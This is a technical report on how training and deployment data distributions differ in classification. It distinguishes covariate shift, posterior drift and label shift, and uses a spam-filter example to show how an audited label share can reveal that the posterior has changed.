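# Covariate shift and posterior drift: working out what changed between training and deployment data in classification

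## The two parts of a change in data, and what they are called

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. An email filter labels messages as spam or legitimate, and a diagnostic tool labels scans as healthy or diseased. Developers usually build classifiers by supervised learning, in which they collect training data, inputs whose labels they know, and fit a model that predicts the label from the input. Deployment data often follow a different distribution from the training data, although textbook versions of the method assume that the two distributions are the same. For example, spammers change their wording, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a company takes its product to another country, and a classifier that did well in testing begins to make more mistakes.

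To repair the classifier, developers have to work out what changed. The mix of inputs may have changed, so that more messages contain links, or the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, so that a message with a link is more likely to be spam than it used to be. If only the mix has changed, the old labels are still right for each kind of message, and developers can often reuse the old messages by giving them new weights. If the relation has changed, some of what the classifier learned is now false, and reweighting the old messages will not correct it.

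### Two ways to read one table

Suppose a filter uses only one feature of each message, whether it contains a link. The letter a stands for a message without a link, and b for a message with one. The developers have labelled 1,000 messages.

| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (no link) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| b (link) | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of the input X and the label Y, where Y = 1 means spam. P is the joint distribution in training, and Q is the one in deployment. Expressions such as P(X) and P(Y|X) are also general names for the parts of a distribution.

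The rows split the joint distribution in one possible way, into P(X) and P(Y|X). P(X) is the mix of inputs, here half a and half b. P(Y|X) is the mix of labels at each input, here 20% spam for a and 60% spam for b. The probability that Y = 1 given X = x is called the posterior, η(x), so η_P(a) = 0.2 and η_P(b) = 0.6.

The columns give another. P(Y) is the mix of labels, and with two labels a single number describes it: the label share, or prior, π_P = 0.4. P(X|Y) is the class-conditional distribution, meaning the mix of inputs within one class. A quarter of the spam is a and three quarters is b, while two thirds of the legitimate mail is a. Either pair of factors rebuilds the whole table:

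P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Bayes' rule connects the two pairs:

η(x) = π P(x|Y=1) / [π P(x|Y=1) + (1 − π) P(x|Y=0)]

For b this is 0.4 × 0.75 divided by (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3), or 0.3/0.5, which is the 0.6 in the table. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, uses the symbols π and η and calls them prior and posterior because the label is unknown and the classifier must predict it from the input. Some authors choose a factorisation according to whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs, but both factorisations are always mathematically valid.

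### Kinds of change

The broadest term is dataset shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Its example is a spam filter that took years to build and then receives new types of spam. Since both products above equal the joint distribution, any dataset shift changes at least one factor in each. Input change is a narrower term, meaning that P(X) differs between training and deployment, whether or not P(Y|X) does.

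Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). Suppose the share of messages with links rises from a half to three quarters and each kind of message keeps its old spam rate. A thousand deployment messages then include 250 without links (a), of which 50 are spam, and 750 with links (b), of which 450 are spam. Half the mail is now spam, although neither kind of message is more likely to be spam than before. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 book gives a medical example, in which a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the lung cancer risk of a person with given smoking habits.

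Posterior drift is any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too. Suppose half the messages are still a and half are still b, but scams replace some of the legitimate newsletters, so 80% of b messages are now spam instead of 60%. The overall spam rate again rises to 50%. An operator who knew only the overall rate could not tell this case from the covariate shift.

Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose the filter moves to a company whose servers already block most spam, regardless of whether it contains a link, so that only 10% of the remaining mail is spam. Of 1,000 messages, 100 are spam (25 of a and 75 of b) and 900 are legitimate (600 of a and 300 of b). The proportions of a and b within each class are unchanged, but the posterior for a falls to 25/625, or 0.04, and for b from 0.6 to 75/375, or 0.2. Label shift has produced posterior drift, and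 a message with a link is now probably legitimate. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diagnosis, where a disease can become more common without any change in its symptoms.

If every b message were spam and no a message were, however, a change in the spam share would not change P(Y|X), and the case would count as both label shift and covariate shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) construct such a case in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, with two classes whose inputs occupy separate ranges.

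In ordinary use, concept shift means that a label changes meaning, as when a company decides that unwanted newsletters now count as spam. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names for soft drinks in different parts of the United States. Formal definitions of concept shift vary more than this ordinary use suggests.

The filter's figures in each case are as follows.

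| | Training | Covariate shift | Posterior drift, inputs fixed | Label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a link | 50% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Spam among all messages | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Spam among a messages | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Spam among b messages | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Links among spam | 75% | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Links among legitimate mail | 33% | 60% | 20% | 33% |

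### Weights, calibration and overlap

An importance weight is the ratio of the deployment density to the training density at an input. In the covariate shift example, it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for b. If the developers count each training message with input a as half a message and each one with input b as one and a half, the 400 spam messages become 50 + 450 = 500, which is the correct deployment figure. This calculation requires no deployment labels. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that, in large samples, this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to fit the true relation. Developers rarely know the two densities, but they can estimate the ratio with a domain classifier, a second model trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs.

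The method requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. In the label shift example, the weights are 1.25 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method estimates the spam share at 35%, but the true share is 10%. In the posterior drift example, P(X) did not change, so every weight equals 1 and the method has no effect.

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 60% of the messages to which it gives a 60% chance of being spam are spam. González and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular sample. A filter that outputs 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b is calibrated on the training data and stays calibrated under the covariate shift. It is not calibrated under the label shift, because it still outputs 0.6 for b when the true rate is 0.2. Covariate shift can also break calibration. A filter that outputs 0.4 for every message is calibrated in training, where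 40% of all mail is spam, but not after a change in the mix of inputs raises that share to 50%.

Overlap is the region of inputs that occur in both training and deployment. Suppose a third kind of message, c, with a QR code, turns up only after deployment. Computing its importance weight would require dividing by zero. Its training posterior η_P(c) is also undefined, because the training distribution contains no such messages. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that where deployment inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, the average difference between the two posteriors can take arbitrary values. They propose comparing each deployment input with nearby training inputs instead, which gives a definite answer to a somewhat different question.

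*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a standard textbook example of covariate shift, in which a cat-and-dog classifier learns from photographs and is then used on cartoons. If the training set has no cartoons, there is no overlap between the two kinds of input, and the training data cannot confirm that P(Y|X) is the same for both. The claim rests instead on what people know about cats, and most people would accept that a cartoon cat is a cat.

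### Conflicting names

Shimodaira's definition of covariate shift concerned only the inputs: their density in the observed data differs from their density in the data for evaluation. Later authors completed it in different ways. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the results. Several definitions add that P(Y|X) stays fixed. A paper by Bickel and colleagues contains two definitions that are not equivalent, one letting the training and test distributions differ arbitrarily and the other holding P(Y|X) constant. Cieslak and Chawla go further and say that covariate shift has occurred when P(Y|X) differs between two values of a latent (unobserved) variable, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. (Chawla is also a co-author of the 2012 survey.)

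The survey proposed a taxonomy to end the confusion. Dataset shift is any difference in the joint distribution. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed, and prior probability shift, the older name for label shift, is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed or, in problems where labels cause inputs, a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. The taxonomy has no name for changes in both factors at once, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

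That seems too pessimistic, at least for the split into P(X) and P(Y|X). The label shift example changes both factors, yet Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* calls it easy to correct when the new label share is known. The correction keeps P(X|Y), substitutes the new P(Y), and applies Bayes' rule. This works because P(X|Y) is fixed, so the new P(Y) determines both changes.

In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) use "class drift" for any change in P(Y|X), such as when a new tax law alters which taxpayers count as compliant, and "pure class drift" when P(X) does not change. They object to the definition of prior probability shift with an example of two products that sell in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. If the maker halves one product's defect rate, P(Y|X) changes, but that product's share of all defects also falls from a half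 to a third. P(X|Y) has therefore changed too, so the definition excludes the case. The 2012 taxonomy covers this case under concept shift, which weakens the objection.

Two years later, *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) switched to "posterior drift" for the size of the change in P(Y|X), averaged over inputs, again with no condition on P(X). Both papers use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which others call dataset shift.

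Others use "posterior drift" much more narrowly. Scott requires that P(X) be the same in both distributions and that a strictly increasing function φ link the posteriors, η_P(x) = φ(η_Q(x)). The motivating case is a human annotator who makes mistakes but is still more likely to answer "spam" when the message is more likely to be spam. An increasing φ preserves the ranking of inputs, so if a and b swapped spam rates, leaving a at 60% and b at 20%, Scott's definition would not apply even though P(Y|X) would have changed a great deal. Scott also has a looser model, "covariate shift with posterior drift", which keeps φ but lets P(X) vary. This model includes label shift.

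In the introduction to *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) say that posterior drift happens when P(X) is the same and the posteriors differ. Their examples include crowdsourced labels alongside expert ones, and disease rates that fall as treatment improves. In their formal model, the inputs need only come from "almost the same" distributions, with the same range and bounded densities, but the model also requires both posteriors to be on the same side of one half at every input. The label shift example fails this condition at b, where the posterior goes from 0.6 to 0.2.

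Recent papers still disagree about these terms. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) keeps Scott's condition on P(X) but lets the posteriors differ in any way, then describes posterior drift as a special case of Scott's looser model. That is true of Scott's definition but not of the paper's own, as swapping a and b shows. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) also requires equal P(X), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the same definition to "concept shift". In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), Zhu, Deng and colleagues, including Scott, use the term for cases where P(Y|X) varies across domains and the best classifier may vary with it, for instance because annotators disagree about whether a sentence is offensive.

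From here on, this report uses "posterior drift" in its wide sense, for any change in P(Y|X). This suits diagnosis because an operator does not know in advance whether P(X) stayed the same or whether the ranking of inputs was preserved. "Covariate shift" keeps its strict meaning, in which P(Y|X) is exactly the same, and "input change" means a difference in P(X), with no claim about P(Y|X). "Label shift" covers what others call prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change or global drift, which are four of the names listed by González and colleagues. "Concept shift" and "concept drift" appear only alongside the author whose definition applies.

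### What an observer can see

Labelled training data reveal all four parts of P, up to sampling error, and nothing about Q.

Unlabelled deployment inputs usually arrive next. They can be used to determine the deployment P(X), and so whether there is input change, but not P(Y|X). *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so the inputs are just as they would be without any change. Many methods start from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. As *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out, these data may not identify an arbitrary shift, so each such method has to assume some similarity between the training and deployment distributions.

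Sometimes the operator also knows the deployment label share, P(Y), perhaps from an audit or a disease registry. Together with the inputs, it determines the row and column totals of the deployment table but not the cells. With 250 messages of a, 750 of b and 500 spam in all, the spam could split as 50 and 450, as in the covariate shift example. It could also split as 125 and 375, in which case links would no longer help predict spam.

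If the operator labels a random sample of deployment messages, they can estimate all four parts of Q, though the estimate of η_Q will be uncertain for rare inputs. Labels collected in other ways give less information. An operator who checks only messages with links learns η_Q(b) but neither η_Q(a) nor π_Q. One who relies on users' spam reports learns at best P(X|Y=1), the distribution of inputs among spam messages, and only if users report spam with links as readily as spam without them.

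## When a stable share of labels means the posterior has changed

The row and column totals of the deployment table can be enough to show that the posterior has changed, even though they do not determine the table's cells. The clearest case is when kinds of input that used to have many positive labels become more common, but the overall share of positive labels stays the same.

Suppose the share of messages with links (b) rises from a half to three quarters, as in the covariate shift example, but an audit finds that 40% of all messages are still spam. At the old spam rates of 20% for messages without links (a) and 60% for those with links, the overall spam share would have risen to 50%, so at least one of the rates must have fallen. If the rate for a is still 20%, the rate for b must be 350/750, or about 46.7%.

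| | Deployment messages | Spam at the old rates | Spam if only b's rate changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (no link) | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| b (link) | 750 | 450 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |

The audit total puts b's spam rate between 20%, if every a message is spam, and 53.3% (400/750), if none is. Even the upper limit is below b's earlier rate, so b's rate fell. The total does not show that a's rate stayed the same.

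### The label-share identity

The same reasoning works for any inputs. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs in training and deployment. The label share is the average of the posterior over the inputs:

π_P = ∫ η_P(x) p(x) dx and π_Q = ∫ η_Q(x) q(x) dx

With only a and b, the integrals are sums of two products. A third quantity mixes the two distributions. It is E_Q[η_P] = ∫ η_P(x) q(x) dx, the average of the old posterior over the new inputs, and it is the label share that deployment would have if the posterior had not changed. Adding it to π_Q − π_P and subtracting it again gives the identity

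π_Q − π_P = ∫ η_P (q − p) dx + ∫ (η_Q − η_P) q dx

The integral with q − p is the input term, and the one with η_Q − η_P is the posterior term. In the example, the input term is 0.2 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.10. If only b's rate changed, the posterior term is 0.75 × (0.467 − 0.6) = −0.10.

When the label share is stable, the left side is zero, so the input term and the posterior term must cancel. If the input term is not zero, the posterior term cannot be zero either. A fixed posterior would make the posterior term zero, so the posterior must have changed.

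Demographers have used this arithmetic since the 1950s. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) recount in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for splitting the difference between two groups' death rates into a part due to the groups' composition by age, sex and race, and a part due to different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. The method needs only proportions, not individual records. Kitagawa's two-part version weights each part by the average of the two groups, which in the spam example gives +8.3 and −8.3 points instead of +10 and −10. A three-part version separates out the interaction between the two changes. The version with the old posterior in the input term is more convenient for diagnosis because an operator can compute that term without deployment labels.

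### How much the posterior must have changed

Subtracting E_Q[η_P] from π_Q leaves only the posterior term, which is the average of η_Q − η_P over the deployment inputs. The size of an average is never more than the average of the sizes, so

E_Q|η_Q − η_P| ≥ |π_Q − E_Q[η_P]|

In the example the right side is |0.40 − 0.50|, so the posterior must have changed by at least ten percentage points on average, weighting each kind of message by its share of deployment mail. The bound does not show which kind changed, or whether the average change was larger than ten points. The average change is exactly ten points if b alone falls to 46.7%, or if both kinds fall by ten points. If a instead rises to 40% and b falls to 40%, the overall share is the same, but the average change is twenty points and links are no longer informative.

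The inference also needs overlap between the training and deployment inputs. Suppose 5% of deployment messages are of the QR-code kind, c, for which η_P is undefined, with 25% still a and 70% b. At the old rates, a and b would contribute 5 + 42 = 47 spam messages per hundred. The audit finds only 40 in total, so even if no c message is spam, a and b are seven short, and the posterior must have changed for at least one of them. If c had made up half the mail, with 10% a and 40% b, then a and b would have contributed 26 spam messages per hundred at the old rates. The other 14 could have been c messages, so the audit would not have shown whether the posterior had changed for a or b.

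Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, states the requirement as absolute continuity, which means that any set of inputs with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in deployment. The reverse need not hold, because inputs that appear only in training have no weight in the average.

### Why the inputs can change and the share stay put

The identity does not imply that P(Y|X) must have changed whenever P(X) changes and P(Y) does not. That claim holds for a filter with a single yes-or-no feature if the two kinds of message have different spam rates, because any change in the mix then changes the expected share of spam. With three or more kinds of message, the mix can change while P(Y) and P(Y|X) both stay the same.

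Suppose the filter distinguishes messages with no link, messages with a link to a well-known site, and messages with a link to an unfamiliar site, and their spam rates are 20%, 40% and 60% respectively. In training, each kind makes up a third of the mail, so 40% of all mail is spam. In deployment, messages with links to well-known sites disappear, and the other two kinds each make up half the mail. The spam share is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as in training. P(X) has changed, but P(Y) and the posterior for any message that still arrives are the same.

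The mistaken claim probably comes from reading Bayes' rule too quickly and overlooking p(x|y). *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) opens its account of drift with the rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x). If p(x) changes and p(y) does not, p(y|x) can still stay the same, because p(x|y) can change by the same factor as p(x). In the example with three kinds of messages, those without links go from a third of all mail to a half, and from a sixth of the spam to a quarter. Both shares grow by half, so the spam rate among these messages stays at 20%.

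A change in P(Y) does, however, require a change in P(X) or P(Y|X), as Webb and colleagues note. If neither changes, both terms on the right side of the identity are zero.

A stable share does imply something about P(X|Y) when the inputs change. P(X) is the average of the two class-conditional distributions, weighted by the label shares:

P(X) = π P(X|Y=1) + (1 − π) P(X|Y=0)

As González and colleagues point out, if π stays the same and P(X) changes, at least one of the class-conditional distributions must also change. Usually both do, but only one changes if, for example, the posterior stays fixed and the only change is that some kinds of message that are never spam replace others that are never spam.

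### When the input term is likely to be zero

Written with importance weights, the condition for a zero input term is easier to interpret. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weights average 1 over the training data, so

∫ η_P (q − p) dx = E_P[(w − 1) η_P] = Cov_P(w, η_P)

The input term is the covariance, across the training inputs, between an input's weight (how many times as common it has become) and how likely it was to be positive. In the running example, b has both the larger weight (1.5 against 0.5) and the higher spam rate, so the covariance is positive, at 0.10. In a second example, three kinds of message have weights of 1.5, 0 and 1.5 and spam rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the covariance is zero.

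An exact zero is a special case, because three kinds of message can appear in many proportions and only those satisfying one equation keep the expected share at 40%. If the remaining mail had split 45% to 55% instead of evenly, the expected share under the old rates would have been 42%, and an observed 40% would have meant a small posterior drift.

A covariance near zero is much less unusual, because many features have little to do with the label. If more people start to write from their phones, and the device is unrelated to whether a message is spam or has a link, the inputs change but the expected spam share does not. In high-dimensional data such as images or text, much of the change may be unrelated to the label. Symmetry can also keep the label share stable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with inputs that form two bell-shaped clusters centred at −2 and 2, which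 then move to −1 and 1, while the posterior stays at 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)). The inputs are symmetric around zero and the posteriors at x and −x sum to 1, so the label share is one half both before and after the shift. This is a valid counterexample to the stronger claim, although they do not present it as one.

González and colleagues call such cases "global pure covariate shift", meaning that P(X) and P(X|Y) change while P(Y) and P(Y|X) do not. To simulate it, they have a classifier sort Amazon reviews of books and electronics into positive and negative, and they change the ratio of the two categories. With three-star reviews left out, as in the experiment, about 82% of the book reviews and 70% of the electronics reviews in the original data are positive, so a move from books towards electronics would lower the expected share of positive reviews. González and colleagues avoid this by sampling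 both categories with the same share of positive reviews, for example 50%, which makes the category unrelated to the label. The posterior also stays fixed as long as the text of a review shows which category it belongs to.

Their real-world example of pure covariate shift is less convincing. A sensor is partly damaged, or a camera is used in new lighting, so the measurements change but the prevalence of the classes does not. Suppose the filter's link detector develops a fault and reports a link in half of the messages that have none, chosen at random. Of 1,000 messages like those in training, it now reports 250 as a, of which 50 are spam, and 750 as b, of which 350 are spam, the same figures as in the running example. The mail is the same as before, but the posterior for b has fallen from 60% to 46.7% because some of the reported links are now false.

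Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, describe the numerical equivalent, in which every reading rises by two units and the class proportions stay the same. Many members of the class with lower readings now have readings that used to be typical of the higher class. Averaging the old posterior over the new readings therefore overestimates the higher class's share, so the posterior must have changed. They use the case to dispute the view of Moreno-Torres and colleagues that P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely change together. They do not count how often such changes occur, but faulty or recalibrated instruments are common enough that the objection seems fair. When an instrument has changed and the class proportions have not, it is safer to expect posterior drift than covariate shift.

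### A textbook example of covariate shift that is not one

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give another example, meant to show that covariate shift can harm a classifier. In training, the two classes are equally common and each has a normal distribution with variance 0.5, centred at −1.5 for the negative class and 1.5 for the positive class. In the test data, the centres are −1.5 and 0.5. They say that P(Y|X) stays the same and that the optimal boundary between the classes moves.

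The two statements cannot both be true. The boundary that minimises errors lies where the posterior crosses one half, whatever the distribution of the inputs, so it cannot move if the posterior is fixed.

The posteriors are not hard to work out. With equal classes, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the positive class is the squared distance from x to the negative centre minus the squared distance to the positive centre, divided by twice the variance. Twice the variance is 1 here, so the log-odds are

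training: (x + 1.5)² − (x − 1.5)² = 6x

test: (x + 1.5)² − (x − 0.5)² = 4x + 2

The boundary, where the log-odds are zero, moves from x = 0 in training to x = −0.5 in the test data because the posterior has changed. An input at −0.25 had an 18% chance of being positive in training and has a 73% chance in the test data.

Under covariate shift with the same test inputs, the log-odds would stay at 6x, and the two clusters would no longer match the two classes. Averaging the training posterior over each test cluster gives about 2.6% positives in the cluster centred at −1.5 and 74.3% in the one centred at 0.5. The clusters are equally large, so about 38% of all labels would be positive. In the example as drawn, the share stays at 50%. The input term is therefore about −0.12 and the posterior term about +0.12, which means the posterior has changed by at least about 12 percentage points on average.

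The mistake would affect the choice of repair. Importance weighting keeps the old posterior, so in a large enough sample it would leave this classifier's boundary at 0. With the classes as drawn, that boundary misclassifies about 12.8% of the test data, while the boundary at −0.5 misclassifies 7.9%.

### Turning the identity into a test

Under covariate shift, π_Q = E_Q[η_P]. Tasche gives this equation as the basis for estimating an unknown label share before deployment labels arrive. If the operator already knows the share, they can use the equation to test whether the posterior is fixed. The operator averages the classifier's scores over a representative sample of deployment inputs and subtracts the result from the known share. In the running example, the mean score is 0.50 and the known share is 0.40, so the gap is −0.10. The share does not have to be stable, but it has to come from an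 independent source such as an audit or a registry, because a share estimated by averaging the same scores would pass automatically.

Medical researchers use the term calibration-in-the-large for the observed risk minus the mean predicted risk. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* reports it for models built on some databases and tested on another. The two risks often differed, except with a stacking ensemble, which learns how to combine the predictions of several models. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* reports a much larger gap. One model did not use infection prevalence, and its mean predicted risk was almost identical in three successive periods, but the observed risk in the second period was ten times that in the first. Since the mean prediction had barely changed, a change in the mix of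 patients could not explain the increase. Models that also used estimates of infection prevalence came close to the observed risk in all three periods, though in the first they were less well calibrated than the simpler model.

#### Calibration

The test assumes that the scores equal η_P, or at least have the same average as η_P over the deployment inputs. Ordinary calibration on the training data does not guarantee this. For example, the filter that outputs 0.4 for every message is calibrated on the training data, but under the covariate shift its mean score stays at 0.4 while the spam share rises to 50%, so the test wrongly indicates posterior drift. In the running example, the posterior does drift, but the test misses it because this filter's mean score and the spam share are both 40%.

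For a score s(x), the error in the mean is

E_Q[s] − E_Q[η_P] = E_P[w(X) (s(X) − Y)]

For the constant filter this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 0.5 × 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.10. The right side involves only training labels and importance weights, so an operator can check it before running the test. The operator reweights held-out labelled data to resemble the deployment inputs, then compares the weighted mean score with the weighted label share. If the two differ, the scores are wrong for this mix of inputs.

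Some methods build the condition into the classifier. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues for multi-accurate classifiers, whose average error is close to zero under every weighting in a chosen collection. If the collection includes the true importance weight, the mean score is close to correct under covariate shift, even for a deployment population the developers never saw. Multicalibration is a stronger property that also requires accuracy at each score level. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), recent work finds that multicalibrated predictors do as well as standard reweighting under covariate shift, and often better, both overall and within subgroups. The guarantee depends on choosing a collection that contains a weighting close to the true importance weight.

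#### Sampling error

Even with perfect scores, the gap will rarely be exactly zero in a finite sample. In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) use simulation to find how large a gap chance can produce. They treat each patient's predicted risk as the true probability, draw many artificial sets of outcomes, and count how often the simulated gap is as large as the real one. For the spam filter, with an audit of 100 deployment messages, the gap has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so a ten-point gap is only just over two standard errors. With 1,000 messages, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

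These figures leave out the uncertainty in the scores. The rates of 20% and 60% were each estimated from 500 training messages, which adds a standard error of about 1.7 points, however many deployment messages the operator audits. The problem is worse when inputs that were rare in training become more common in deployment. If only 20 training messages had contained links, the uncertainty in b's rate alone would have added about eight points. A flexible model may also be biased for such inputs, because errors on them added little to its training loss. Tasche attributes this concern to Storkey and notes that importance weighting can reduce the bias but makes the procedure more complicated.

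#### Samples balanced by design

Sometimes a label share is stable because somebody made it so. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention studies that sample one class at less than its natural rate to save money, and developers often assemble test sets with equal numbers of each class. Choosing examples by their label changes the posterior within the sample. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share and rescales the results to add up to 1. (The derivation says at one point that the two posteriors are equal, where it needs the class-conditional distributions to be equal. The formula is correct.)

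Suppose the developers take equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages from last year's mail, in which 40% was spam. For a message without a link, the formula turns 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.25 and 0.667, so the posterior in the balanced sample is 0.25/0.917, or 27.3%. For a message with a link it is 69.2%. This year links are more common, but the spam rates are still 20% for messages without a link and 60% for messages with one. Half of this year's mail is spam, so a balanced sample of it looks just like the mail. A classifier that has learned the posteriors of last year's balanced sample gives this year's sample a mean score of 58.7%, against a label share of 50%. The test therefore shows a gap of almost nine points. The posterior has changed between the two samples but not in the mail, because the developers held the share of spam in the samples at 50%. Anyone who knows the natural shares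 can adjust the scores, as with other repairs for a known share.

The same thing happens in part of the review experiment by González and colleagues. In what they call "global mixed covariate shift", P(Y) is supposed to change while P(Y|X) stays fixed. To produce it, they set the share of positive reviews separately in the training and test data, at 25%, 50% or 75%. If the ratio of books to electronics is the same in both, this is label shift, and the posterior changes.

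#### Passing the test

A gap of zero means only that the changes in the posterior average out to zero over the deployment inputs. For example, if 75% of messages contain links and 50% of all mail is spam, the gap is zero whether the old spam rates still hold or the rates for messages with and without links are now both 50%.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous input. A model gives the correct risk, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), in a population where x has a standard normal distribution. In a second population, x is less spread out and the true risk is 1/(1 + exp(−x/2)). The inputs and the posterior have both changed, and at x = 1 the model predicts 73% where the true risk is 62%. But the distribution of x and both risk curves are symmetric around x = 0, so the mean prediction and the share of positive labels are both still 50%.

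In their simulations, a larger sample did not help the comparison of means detect distortions in the predicted risks that left their mean correct. Even with 1,000 patients, the comparison rejected the distorted model about 5% of the time, as often as it rejected a perfectly calibrated one. For one such distortion, a combined test that also used each patient's own outcome detected the problem more than 99% of the time at that sample size. Finding changes of this kind requires labels for individual cases, not just the total number of positive labels.

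## Choosing the features and the direction of the split

A posterior is the probability of a label given certain features, so whether it has changed depends on which features the operator includes in X. The same mail can show posterior drift with one set of features and covariate shift with another. The operator also has to choose whether to split the joint distribution into P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), because a change that looks simple in one split usually looks complicated in the other.

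### One batch of mail, three sets of features

In one explanation of the running example, the spam rate stayed at 20% for messages without links (a) but fell from 60% to 46.7% for messages with links (b).

Suppose the developers go back to these messages and record where each link leads. Of the 500 training messages with links, 250 linked to well-known sites, and 100 of those (40%) were spam. The other 250 linked to unfamiliar sites, and 200 of those (80%) were spam. In deployment, 625 messages link to well-known sites and 125 to unfamiliar ones. At the training spam rates, 250 + 100 = 350 of these 750 messages (46.7%) would be spam.

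| Features in X | Spam rates in training | Spam rates in deployment | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 40% | None |
| Link or no link | 20%, 60% | 20%, 46.7% | Input change and posterior drift |
| No link, well-known site, unfamiliar site | 20%, 40%, 80% | 20%, 40%, 80% | Covariate shift |

The rate for b is an average over the two kinds of link, weighted by how common each kind is among messages with links. In training it was 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.6, and in deployment it is 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.467. For a filter that only detects links, the posterior has changed, so the old figure of 60% is wrong. Developers who add the link's destination as a feature can keep all three old rates and reweight the old messages.

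In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. Dropping a feature can destroy it as easily as coarsening one. In the original covariate shift example, more links raise the spam share to 50%. Suppose the filter can no longer detect links and uses only the sender's device. If the device is unrelated to links or spam, the spam rate on every device rises from 40% to 50% while the mix of devices stays the same, so the covariate shift has become posterior drift with fixed inputs.

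Label shift still holds after the two kinds of message with links are merged. If each of the three original kinds makes up the same share of spam as before, then so do the two with links combined. The same argument applies to anything computed from the original features, including a classifier's yes-or-no answer, which is why simple methods can estimate a new label share from such answers under label shift. But label shift in the merged features does not imply label shift in the original ones. Links could still appear in 75% of spam after spammers had switched from unfamiliar sites to well-known ones.

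### How much the developers can leave out

Tasche proves that covariate shift in the full set of features carries over to a reduced set, whatever the new mix of inputs, if and only if the reduced set is what statisticians call sufficient. A reduced set is sufficient if, in the training distribution, knowing the other features as well would never change the probability of the label. The theorem assumes that deployment contains no inputs that were absent from training.

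The link feature is not sufficient, because the destination matters too. If every link in deployment led to an unfamiliar site, the spam rate for b would rise from 60% to 80%, even though the rate for each kind of message stayed the same. Tasche's proof also creates a shift by restricting the training distribution to some of its inputs. A shift can still be harmless. For example, the rate for b would stay at 60% if both kinds of link became more common in the same proportion.

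Johansson and colleagues had suggested earlier that reducing the features preserves covariate shift in general only if the reduction is reversible, so that no information is lost. Sufficiency is a weaker condition. The posterior η_P(x) is sufficient by itself, although it is a single number however many features go into it. So is any score from which η_P(x) can be calculated. A yes-or-no answer usually is not, because it merges inputs with different posteriors. Tasche says it never is if one of the features is continuous and related to the label. This is right for posteriors that vary smoothly but slightly too strong in general, since a posterior could jump between just two values at some threshold.

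Tasche illustrates the loss with one continuous feature, x. In training, 30% of cases are positive, and x is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. The log-odds of a positive label given x are therefore 1.5x − 1.97. In deployment, the posterior stays the same, but x has a single normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 1.47, the same variance as in the whole training population. Averaging the posterior over the new inputs gives a positive share of about 76%.

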